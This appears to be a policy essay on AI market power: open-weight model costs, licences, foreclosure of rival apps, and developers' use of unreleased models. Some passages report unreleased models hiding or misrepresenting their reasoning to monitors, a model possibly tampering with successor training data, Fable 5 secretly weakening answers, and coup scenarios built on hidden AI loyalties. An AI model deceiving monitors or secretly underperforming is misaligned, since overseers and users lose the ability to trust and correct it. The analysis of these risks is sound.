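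Occasional private use is more affordable. A law firm searching a confidential archive could rent the server for eight hours for $192. It would still need someone who could set up the model, and Ergo may be awkward to run on other companies' chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, notes that Amazon optimised it for its own chips.

GLM-5.3 is smaller, with about 753 billion weights. Cornelißen calculates that a 467 GB version would just fit on an Apple Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, which costs a little over €10,000. The most compressed version takes 217 GB and gives noticeably worse answers. Even GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion weights, would need at least 160 GB at four bits per weight. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can run only far smaller models.

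Because of these costs, open models give some users much more independence than others. Airbnb can run and retrain a large model, and nobody can easily take it away. A prosperous dental practice could buy the Mac Studio and keep its patients' records in the building, if it knew someone who could set it up. Most people would use the same model through a host, which can refuse customers, raise prices or shut down. They would still be safer than with a closed model, because they could switch to another company that hosts the same weights.

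Small, openly released models matter most where people can't reliably reach hosted ones. A clinic with an unreliable internet connection could run a small model offline on a gaming computer. Even a model about a year behind the best ones may be good enough to draft a letter or explain a standard treatment.

Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that companies that install AI for others are considering customisable open models to control customers' costs. If these companies spread the engineering work over many small clients, more organisations could have a model adapted to their needs without hiring specialists, though they would depend on a new supplier.

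### Dependence on Chinese models

Many of the strongest open models come from China, so avoiding dependence on an American provider can mean depending on a Chinese one. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published the joint report that described the South Korean attack. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the leading models. The report's examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. The parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed contain no accusation that any of these companies broke the law.

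The chairmen compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI models could be even harder to remove, since a company can download one, retrain it, rename it and build it into another product without telling customers where it came from. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removal could take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

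The comparison is persuasive about tracing but weaker about control. Beijing can't switch off Airbnb's copies of Qwen, which run on American computers, and Airbnb has no contract with Alibaba to cancel. But Beijing could stop Alibaba from publishing the next version. Airbnb's assistant would keep working, but competitors would move to better models, and Airbnb would have to retrain a replacement for its own tasks. The House Homeland Security Committee says that replacing a model can take months. That is expensive, but much easier than climbing thousands of towers to replace radios.

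Hidden behaviour is a more serious concern, because running a model on American computers doesn't remove behaviour learned in training. The report warns that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary tests may miss. Any model could have such differences, but a bank has more reason to worry when the developer must answer to a government hostile to the bank's own.

The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported that Congress had already advanced a bill to promote such models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, and that the United States had no open model that could compete on price and performance. Ergo arrived 11 days later and cost about 10% less per task than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's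 test, so this last point may already be out of date. A ban without a good replacement would mainly hurt firms that chose Chinese models because they couldn't afford American ones.

### New licence conditions

Open weights can still come with restrictions on their use. Z.ai's download page for *GLM-5.3* lists the company's own licence instead of a standard open-source one. Cornelißen explains that it resembles the permissive MIT licence and lets people use, change and sell the model. But a company that offers models as a service, and whose group has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it.

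Cornelißen considers the clause practically irrelevant to ordinary businesses, none of which come near the threshold. It could still affect them indirectly, because it covers the largest cloud companies and most small customers can use a model of this size only through a host. If Z.ai refused Amazon or Microsoft, those customers would have fewer hosts to choose from and might pay more. Smaller hosts would gain because their biggest competitors would be excluded.

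Other Chinese developers are changing their terms too. TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The price of free") argues that open-source licences are becoming a way to charge users abroad, and discusses Moonshot and MiniMax as well as Z.ai. The House Homeland Security Committee sees the same shift as part of a strategy to make foreign companies dependent before charging them. An innocent explanation is that training is expensive and developers are losing money. Either way, a company that builds on today's free version can't assume that the next one will have the same terms. American models can have this problem too, since Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo.

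### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

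The exemption protects models people have already downloaded, which no government could recover anyway, while the licensing rule affects future models. If officials took four months to approve each new release, foreigners who wanted the weights would fall four months further behind, although they could use the hosted version in the meantime. Quick approval would change very little, but the draft doesn't specify how long approval will take.

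American policy has so far had nearly the opposite effect, restricting hosted models and leaving open ones alone. If China adopts its draft unchanged, a software firm in Kenya might have to wait for the newest Chinese weights and the newest American hosted models. Neither set of rules would stop it from downloading Ergo or using Kimi through Moonshot's website.

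## Do developers profit from excluding rivals, and would equal-terms rules help?

A company that builds its product on a hosted model often buys from a competitor. The coding tool Cursor, for example, runs partly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell their own coding tools. Such a supplier can sometimes profit by serving its competitors badly. There is little evidence that AI developers have secretly done this to apps built on their models, and when they have openly refused to supply a competitor, they have had other plausible reasons. Rules that make developers disclose how they treat competitors look more promising than rules that force them to supply everyone.

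### Selling to a competitor

Vertical foreclosure happens when a firm that controls an input uses it to weaken the buyers it competes with. For example, a flour mill that also owns a bakery could sell worse flour to other bakeries. Some of their customers would move to the mill's bakery, but some of those bakeries would close or switch to another mill, and the mill would lose their orders. The mill profits from this only if it gains more from the new customers than it loses from the missing orders.

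*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) applies this reasoning to companies that sell access to language models. Such a company could give competing apps slower replies, lower usage limits or fewer features without changing its price, and users might blame the apps. A company whose assistant chooses tools for people could also favour its own tools, for example by having the assistant book flights through the company's travel service even when another was better.

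Owning both the model and the product has benefits too. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a combined firm pays no licence fee to itself, so it gains more from adapting the model to the product. But if the firm uses only its own model, it can't switch to a newcomer's model that would be cheaper to adapt.

### When worse service pays

Besanson's mathematical model has one provider, which sells access to rival apps and also runs its own. The provider gives its own app better service than its rivals when:

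α · m · s_U · [(1 − s_U) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an app's quality that comes from the language model's service rather than the app maker's own work | 0.75 |
| m | Provider's profit margin on its own app | 0.5 |
| s_U | Market share of the provider's app | 0.3 |
| s | Market share of each rival app | 0.1 |
| p | Fee that a rival pays for access | 0.15 |
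| ρ | Probability that a rival enters the market and buys access | 0.5 |
| η | Percentage change in ρ when service improves by 1% | 0.5 |
| q | Quality of service that rivals receive, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

The left side is what the provider gains by attracting more customers to its own app, and the right side is the fees it loses when worse service drives rivals away. In the example, the gain is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 × (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.09 and the loss is 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.075, so worse service is profitable. If the fee doubles to 0.30, the loss rises to 0.15 and the incentive disappears. Doubling η has the same effect, so a provider has less to gain from worse service when its customers can easily leave.

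In this example, seven-eighths of the gain comes from improving the provider's own app (the 0.7 in the brackets) and one-eighth from making a rival's app worse (the 0.1). Unequal service can therefore result mostly from a company improving its own product.

The example holds the market shares and q fixed, but in the full model they depend on the provider's choices, which can reverse the result. If the shares stay the same but the provider chooses the most profitable q, Besanson's equations give a q of about 0.19 (with the paper's standard cost setting, γ = 1). The lost fees then come to about 0.20, more than twice the gain. Unequal service would be profitable only if the fee fell below about 0.03.

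Besanson also rates real companies and puts the gap in service quality at 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, on the scale from 0 to 1. The formula can't produce these numbers. With the paper's values for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4), the left side of the formula can't exceed 0.16 whatever the market shares are, and the gap must be smaller than that. For OpenAI, the left side can't exceed about 0.19. Besanson presents the ratings as a comparison of risks rather than as estimates, and says they depend heavily on a score, absent from the formula, for how many products each company owns.

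The general reasoning still helps identify where the risk lies. Anthropic earned about 80% of its revenue from businesses and API customers, by the estimate Besanson uses, so it had little reason to harm them to benefit its consumer chatbot. The risk is higher in coding, because Anthropic's Claude Code competes directly with tools built on the same models. Besanson found no public evidence of preferential treatment in coding as of April 2026.

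A provider might also treat rivals well until they depend on it, then worsen its service. Suppose an app maker earns $100,000 a year with its current supplier, could earn the same with another, and would have to spend $30,000 to switch. Switching would leave it with $70,000 that year, so the supplier could worsen its service until the app maker's profit fell to just above that amount. Some developers complained in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse and suspected Anthropic of moving computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing this deliberately. Besanson treats the suspicion as an untested hypothesis, since an ordinary shortage of computing power could have looked the same from outside.

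### Withholding a better model

A developer can also disadvantage competitors by keeping its best model from them. Besanson describes this with two numbers. The capability gap, τ, is the difference between the restricted and public models' scores, divided by the restricted model's score. If the restricted model scores 80 and the public model scores 56, τ is 24/80, or 0.3. The excluded share, κ, is the fraction of paying customers who can't use the restricted model. In Besanson's model, the developer gains more from withholding as either number rises, provided the other is above zero.

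For Mythos Preview, Besanson sets τ at 0.25 to 0.40 and κ at 0.95. This value of κ is hard to reconcile with the paper's own data. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, so a κ of 0.95 would mean about 15,000 had access. Besanson counts about 12 partners, which would make κ 0.99996. The correction raises the product of τ and κ only from 0.24–0.38 to 0.25–0.40, and both ranges are above Besanson's threshold of 0.2.

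A bigger problem is that κ gives every customer equal weight. A bakery loses almost nothing when it can't use a model built for finding software flaws, but a security firm may lose clients to a competitor that can. When Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations in June, κ would have fallen by only 0.0005, even if the decision transformed competition among security firms. If two of ten competing security firms have the model, the useful figure is the share of those firms excluded, which is 80%.

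The theory also leaves out part of the cost of withholding. Its proof includes the customers that the developer's own products win, but not the fees the developer could have earned by selling the better model to everyone. The developer also wins those customers only if it competes with the excluded firms. Anthropic sells a security product, Claude Security, but much of the benefit of excluding one security company goes to other security companies.

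Restricting access can benefit society even when the developer profits from it, and Besanson's model allows for such cases. Suppose general release of a language model would cause $1 billion of expected damage, and restricting it costs excluded customers $300 million in lost benefits. Society gains $100 million if the restriction prevents 40% of the damage, but loses $100 million if it prevents only 20%. The developer's profit could be the same in both cases, so outsiders need evidence about the danger as well as the motive.

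### Windsurf and OpenAI

Public disputes between AI companies have mostly been about open refusals to supply. In June 2025 Anthropic cut the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was buying the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The purchase later fell through.

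Kaplan also blamed a shortage of computing power. That may well have been true, but a shortage also makes excluding a competitor cheaper. A company that has sold all its capacity can give the competitor's share to another customer and lose no revenue, whereas with spare capacity it would lose the competitor's fees.

Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, and that Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

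Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its service to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", as The American Bazaar quotes them. Taken literally, this could cover almost any coding assistant built on Claude, since Anthropic sells one too, but Anthropic supplies several of them. A broad ban that a company rarely enforces lets it choose which competitors to tolerate, which makes it hard for a small firm to plan.

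### Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker in August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The Cursor contract also gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

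Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be neutral infrastructure, while Musk said he did not care at all.

The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended the November deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that added Astra and kept its existing models in the product, which had been renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal strengthened protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs. OpenAI also credited technical progress by the two companies.

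OpenAI's stated reason fits this outcome well, since the company objected to a lack of safeguards and resumed normal supply after getting better ones. A commercial motive also fits, because OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, competes with Cursor, and developers who wanted Astra might have moved to Codex to get it. But if Truell's 5% was right, most Cursor users already relied on other models and would have had little reason to leave. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out that Cursor's new owner was also a frontier developer, whose Grok 4.5 Cursor offered on every plan. A small independent tool would have had much less to fall back on.

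Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, although it had cut off Windsurf over a similar takeover. IDC (2026), a market research firm, suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to protect its access to SpaceX's computing power. IDC infers this from the companies' interests, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. If IDC is right, SpaceX was protected because it owned something Anthropic needed, which few of Anthropic's customers do.

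### Hidden limits in Fable 5

The case closest to the secretly worse service Besanson describes involved other AI developers rather than app makers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately limited the model's help with frontier AI development, such as designing chips or building systems for training large models. Fable did not tell users about this limit, although it did tell them when it switched to an older model for hacking and biology. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the policy appeared in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document.

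Anthropic said it imposed the limits because recent models could speed up their own development. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's argument that limiting models' help with this work would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

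Researchers objected within hours. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research, so the policy would increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Fable now openly redirects such requests to Opus 4.8, so competitors still get a weaker model but know when this happens.

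Ng (2026), in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, compared the restriction to Microsoft banning people from using its tools to write competing software, and accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to hinder competitors. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the safety document, argues that Anthropic could legitimately refuse this help even if its motives were partly commercial, but calls the secrecy a serious mistake. The review is right to separate refusal from secrecy, because a researcher who is openly refused can use another model, while one who gets a secretly weakened answer may spend weeks on a bad design and never learn why it failed.

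### What the law already covers

Competition law offers excluded customers limited help. American and European courts generally let a firm choose its customers, and make a dominant firm supply a competitor only in narrow circumstances. Dominance would be hard to prove here. Besanson cites an estimate that Anthropic had 32% of business API use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. Cases are also slow. The European Commission opened its case against Google for favouring its own shopping service in 2010, fined the company €2.4 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024.

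The European Union also has rules that make it easier to change cloud suppliers. Since September 2025 customers have been able to leave on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days, and from January 2027 the old supplier can't charge them for switching. The Next Web notes that nobody has ruled on whether these rights cover access to a language model. The rules also protect customers who want to leave, and in Cursor's case it was the supplier that wanted to end the relationship.

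### Four proposed duties

Besanson proposes duties for providers when other firms depend on their models, they compete with their customers in several markets, switching is hard, and there is evidence of unequal treatment. The paper concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four conditions. But the last condition requires a measured gap in service or a large, poorly explained gap in access, and nobody had systematically measured service gaps. Besanson's estimate that discrimination costs society $35 billion to $95 billion a year also assumes that this unmeasured discrimination exists, and that it costs each user roughly $8 to $25.

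Equal service would mean that a provider could not give its own apps materially faster or more reliable access than similar customers get. Auditors would send identical requests through the provider's app and its API for several months and compare the results. This could work well for speed, errors and usage limits. Quality is harder to compare because the provider's app may add its own instructions or search tools, so Besanson would tolerate small gaps. Random testing would also miss narrow restrictions. If Fable's hidden limits affected 0.03% of requests, an auditor who sent 10,000 typical requests would expect to trigger them only three times. Researchers learned of these limits because Anthropic had published the policy, which suggests that requiring providers to disclose deliberate limits would reveal more than random tests.

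Transparent routing would require an assistant's owner to record which tools the assistant could have chosen, which one it chose, and any commercial relationship that influenced which tools were eligible. It would also bar the owner from systematically favouring its own tools when others were objectively better. People often disagree about what is better. For example, one traveller may want the cheapest flight and another may want one they can cancel. But the records would let an auditor see whether the assistant chose the owner's tools unusually often, and keeping them would be a small burden if the owner removed personal details.

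A non-discrimination rule would require developers to offer similar customers fair and reasonable terms, and would forbid retaliation against customers who also use other suppliers. The main objection is security, because a developer forced to serve every competitor might have to serve one that was copying its model through distillation. Besanson exempts abuse prevention from the equal-service duty, and a similar exemption would be sensible here. A regulator could let developers ban distillation but not let them deny competitors ordinary programming help. Programming help for building frontier models would remain disputed, because Anthropic considers it a safety risk.

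The Cursor dispute shows how hard such a rule would be to enforce. OpenAI could have argued that a buyer with a history of broken contracts was not similar to its other customers, and a regulator would have had to investigate each alleged breach. The companies settled in 14 weeks, far less time than a competition case takes. A more practical rule might require a supplier to keep serving an existing customer, and to include new models, while an arbitrator decides the dispute, unless the supplier can show an immediate security danger.

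The duty to disclose withheld models would apply when a provider gives some customers a better model than others. The provider would have to publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and state the conditions for wider release. Developers can do most of this without revealing anything useful to attackers, and Anthropic and OpenAI already publish admission criteria. Deciding who has a comparable need is harder. Besanson judged that Project Glasswing met the test in April partly because it included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. Their membership doesn't show whether smaller security firms with the same need got in.

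A developer could also avoid the disclosure duty by withholding its best model from all customers, because the duty applies only when a provider treats some customers differently from others. Strict rules about who gets a restricted model could therefore encourage developers to keep the model for their own staff.

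## Should a developer use models that it offers to no one else?

A developer that keeps a model for its own staff avoids disputes over which customers should get it, but also becomes the only organisation able to use what may be the strongest model in existence. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such models, and have used them to prove famous theorems and find weaknesses in encryption. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from criminals who would misuse it. It gives much less protection from a model that the developer can't control, and none from a developer that abuses its advantage. US law does not generally require a company to tell the public that such a model exists.

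### What outsiders know about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The account comes from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees think this is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There has also been debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

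Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed in its reply that such models exist. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even when this hurt the company.

METR's chart of Anthropic's models gives some idea of how large the gap is, which anonymous sources can't show. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared the company's best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points, or roughly nine weeks of progress at the chart's trend. That is three times the gap dprkay found by comparing internal and public models with the same dates, because Brinton also counted the days when staff had a new model and the public had nothing like it. Brinton's figures stop two months before the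 Axios report, so they provide little evidence about the models that alarmed employees in November.

### Theorems from private models

Mathematics shows most clearly what these models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

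Theoretical computer science has changed in the same way. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) simplified and strengthened a proof by an internal Anthropic model that refuted two standard assumptions. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The assumption was that no method could solve it for a list of n numbers in substantially fewer than n² steps. The new method needs about n^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves only about 1% of the steps (10^(6 × 0.0008) ≈ 1.01), so nobody gains useful speed from having the method first. The result matters because researchers had used the assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

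Anyone can read, check and use a published theorem, so a developer can spread knowledge widely by using a private model to prove theorems. The developer still decides which problems to work on and when to announce the answers, and it has a claim to the credit. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, while thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves credit for humans.

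Many young mathematicians expect this to hurt their careers. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so expectations may have worsened since. The survey measured expectations, not how many people left the field, and worried people may have been more willing to answer it.

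AI would threaten these careers even if everyone had the best model, because the problems would still get solved. Secrecy makes the threat harder to plan for. A doctoral student can try each new public model on a thesis problem and change topic if a model comes close to solving it. If the model is private, the student may learn of the threat only when the company announces a proof, perhaps three years into the work.

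### Weaknesses in encryption

Some mathematical results, such as a new way to break the encryption that banks use, are not safe to publish. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each, while testing its unreleased models, had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics behind these methods, so they were there from the start. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

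There is a good case for this secrecy. A software flaw usually needs one repair, but every product that relies on a weak algorithm has to switch to another. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own deadline for switching, which was several years away, but they still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. If they published the method now, attackers could use it long before most organisations had replaced their encryption. The case gets weaker with time because, as the companies acknowledge, other laboratories may find the same weaknesses.

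Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to protect themselves. Suppose a hospital has two record systems that use different algorithms, only one of which is weak, and its staff need six months to move each system. If they knew which was weak, they would move it first and be safe in six months. Guessing would take nine months on average, because they have an even chance of moving the wrong system first and needing 12. But naming the weak algorithm would also show every attacker with a strong model where to look, which is probably why the companies did not do it.

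The official warnings are hard to interpret. On 2 December three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a notice it signed alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. It argues that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming exclusive to two companies and the officials they consult.

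That knowledge could be worth a great deal of money. Bitcoin relies on mathematics called elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and the joint statement did not say whether the weaknesses affect it. The Rupture Brief reports that the price of a bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on the day of the statement and then lost that gain. Ordinary traders had to guess whether Bitcoin was affected. Anyone who knew could have traded on the answer, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

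An intelligence agency that knows the method may also be able to read some of other countries' messages until they replace the weak algorithms. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A ministry in Kenya may have to take the warning on trust and replace everything.

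An earlier secret both protected the public and gave one country an advantage. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted. Don Coppersmith, one of its designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that compares how small changes to a message affect its encrypted form. The team made DES resistant to the attack but kept it secret, partly because publishing it would have reduced the US lead over other countries in cryptography. Outside researchers did not publish the attack until around 1990. Unlike DES users, who were protected throughout, users of the algorithms that failed in 2026 stay exposed until they switch.

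### Keep it inside, wait, or release it first

Developers also use their models to build better ones, which is called recursive self-improvement when each new model speeds up work on the next. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a tentative estimate by METR that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. A company with sole access to the strongest model could therefore use it to get further ahead. Most of the recent proposals concern this use.

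| Proposal | When the developer may use a new model to improve AI | When the public gets the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous models internal | At once | Never, or not until it is safer |
| Anthropic's current experiment | 14 days after training | When Anthropic decides |
| Amodei's proposed law | After 60 to 90 days at first | When the developer decides |
| Brinton's rule | Once the public has it | Before any internal research use |
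| Patel's rule | After the public has had it for 90 days | At least 90 days before it helps build its successor |

Keeping a dangerous model internal stops the public from misusing it. But a developer that can immediately use the model for research gets the full advantage of exclusive access. Stopping training altogether, as some employees want, would prevent this, though it would also mean giving up whatever the next model could do.

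Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow internal use without stopping it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a waiting period during which a developer could not use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

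These waits would probably have modest effects. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait for every improvement to a model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much more critical of the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improvement needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, which he calls optimistic. Even then, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

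A waiting period also leaves the developer with sole use of the model. During the 14 or 90 days, its staff could use the model to find drug compounds, analyse encryption or study competitors, because the rule restricts only AI research. Outsiders can use the time to prepare only if someone tells them what to prepare for.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that no developer be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Developers could take time to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up. A week earlier, Brinton had proposed a simpler rule, that developers should use only publicly released models for their internal research.

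Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow if nobody intervenes. Before a release, a company has to build classifiers and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for tasks that its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work slows its research. The company may also fear a political reaction if each new product threatens more jobs.

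Some evidence suggests that Anthropic already keeps a growing share of its models' work for itself. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel's figures from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimated that Anthropic's own use made up roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of the company's computing went to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. But Anthropic has a strong reason to keep releasing good models for now, because it needs its customers' money and made an operating loss in the third quarter even with it.

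Patel's rule would be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to decide which changes to a model make it a new one, and whether a programmer who asks a model to fix a data-processing script is using it to build its successor. A company could also keep a model private indefinitely if it never used the model for AI research. The rule would therefore have allowed the cryptographic discoveries to happen as they did.

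### Is a model that is unsafe for the public even less safe for research?

Some employees think the best internal models are too dangerous to ever release. Patel replies that a company that can't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build its successor, because monitors that can't catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon can't be relied on to catch it tampering with the next model's training data.

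This argument is persuasive if the model deceives people or resists control, which is what Mills's sources described. Restricting such a model to staff still leaves it inside the company, where it has access to valuable computers and can affect every later model. It could do more damage there than in a customer's spreadsheet.

The argument is much weaker for a model that does what people ask but has dangerous knowledge. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 100,000 requests for help with a weapon. If the public makes two million such requests a year and the company's researchers make none, the model will help the public 20 times and the researchers never. The model would then be too dangerous to release but reasonably safe to use for research, at least if the company can trust its staff and keep thieves out. Patel describes the problems of public release as a subset of the problems of research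 use, but determined human attackers are mainly a problem of public release.

A model that occasionally adds a subtle flaw to the systems it designs might seem harmless to people who use it for letters and recipes. AdamYedidia, who found most of Patel's essay convincing, doubted for this reason or a similar one that a period of public use without problems would show that a model was safe for research. Patel's exemption adds to the doubt, because if the public version refuses to help with frontier research, the public will never test the ability that worries him most. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research once Fable was available to the public, although Fable's safeguards block some of what Mythos can do.

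During ninety days of public use, millions of people would try the model on tasks that no test team had thought of, and independent researchers could look for deception and ways around its safeguards. Governments and competitors could learn how capable it was without relying on leaks. The rule would do more to limit secrecy and exclusive power than to prove that a model was safe to build its successor. For that, a company would still need separate evidence about how the model behaves when it does AI research.

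### From exclusive access to political power

The most serious concern about internal models is that a few people could use one to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse an order or warn the public. If AI systems could do their work, a small group would no longer need their consent.

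If a plot needs 30 people, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 21% (0.95³⁰). If AI reduces the number to five, the chance rises to 77% (0.95⁵). Real conspirators would choose people they trusted, and one person's doubts would affect the others, but a smaller group would still be harder to detect.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A leader could staff a government or army with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could train hidden loyalties into systems that others then use. Or a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities useful for a coup, such as hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. Exclusive access could arise if one company was the first to use AI to automate its own AI research. Its lead of months might then grow into one that would previously have taken years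 to build, and a few executives or officials might secretly direct the equivalent of a huge expert staff. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, set rules for internal use, and let others check that they follow those rules.

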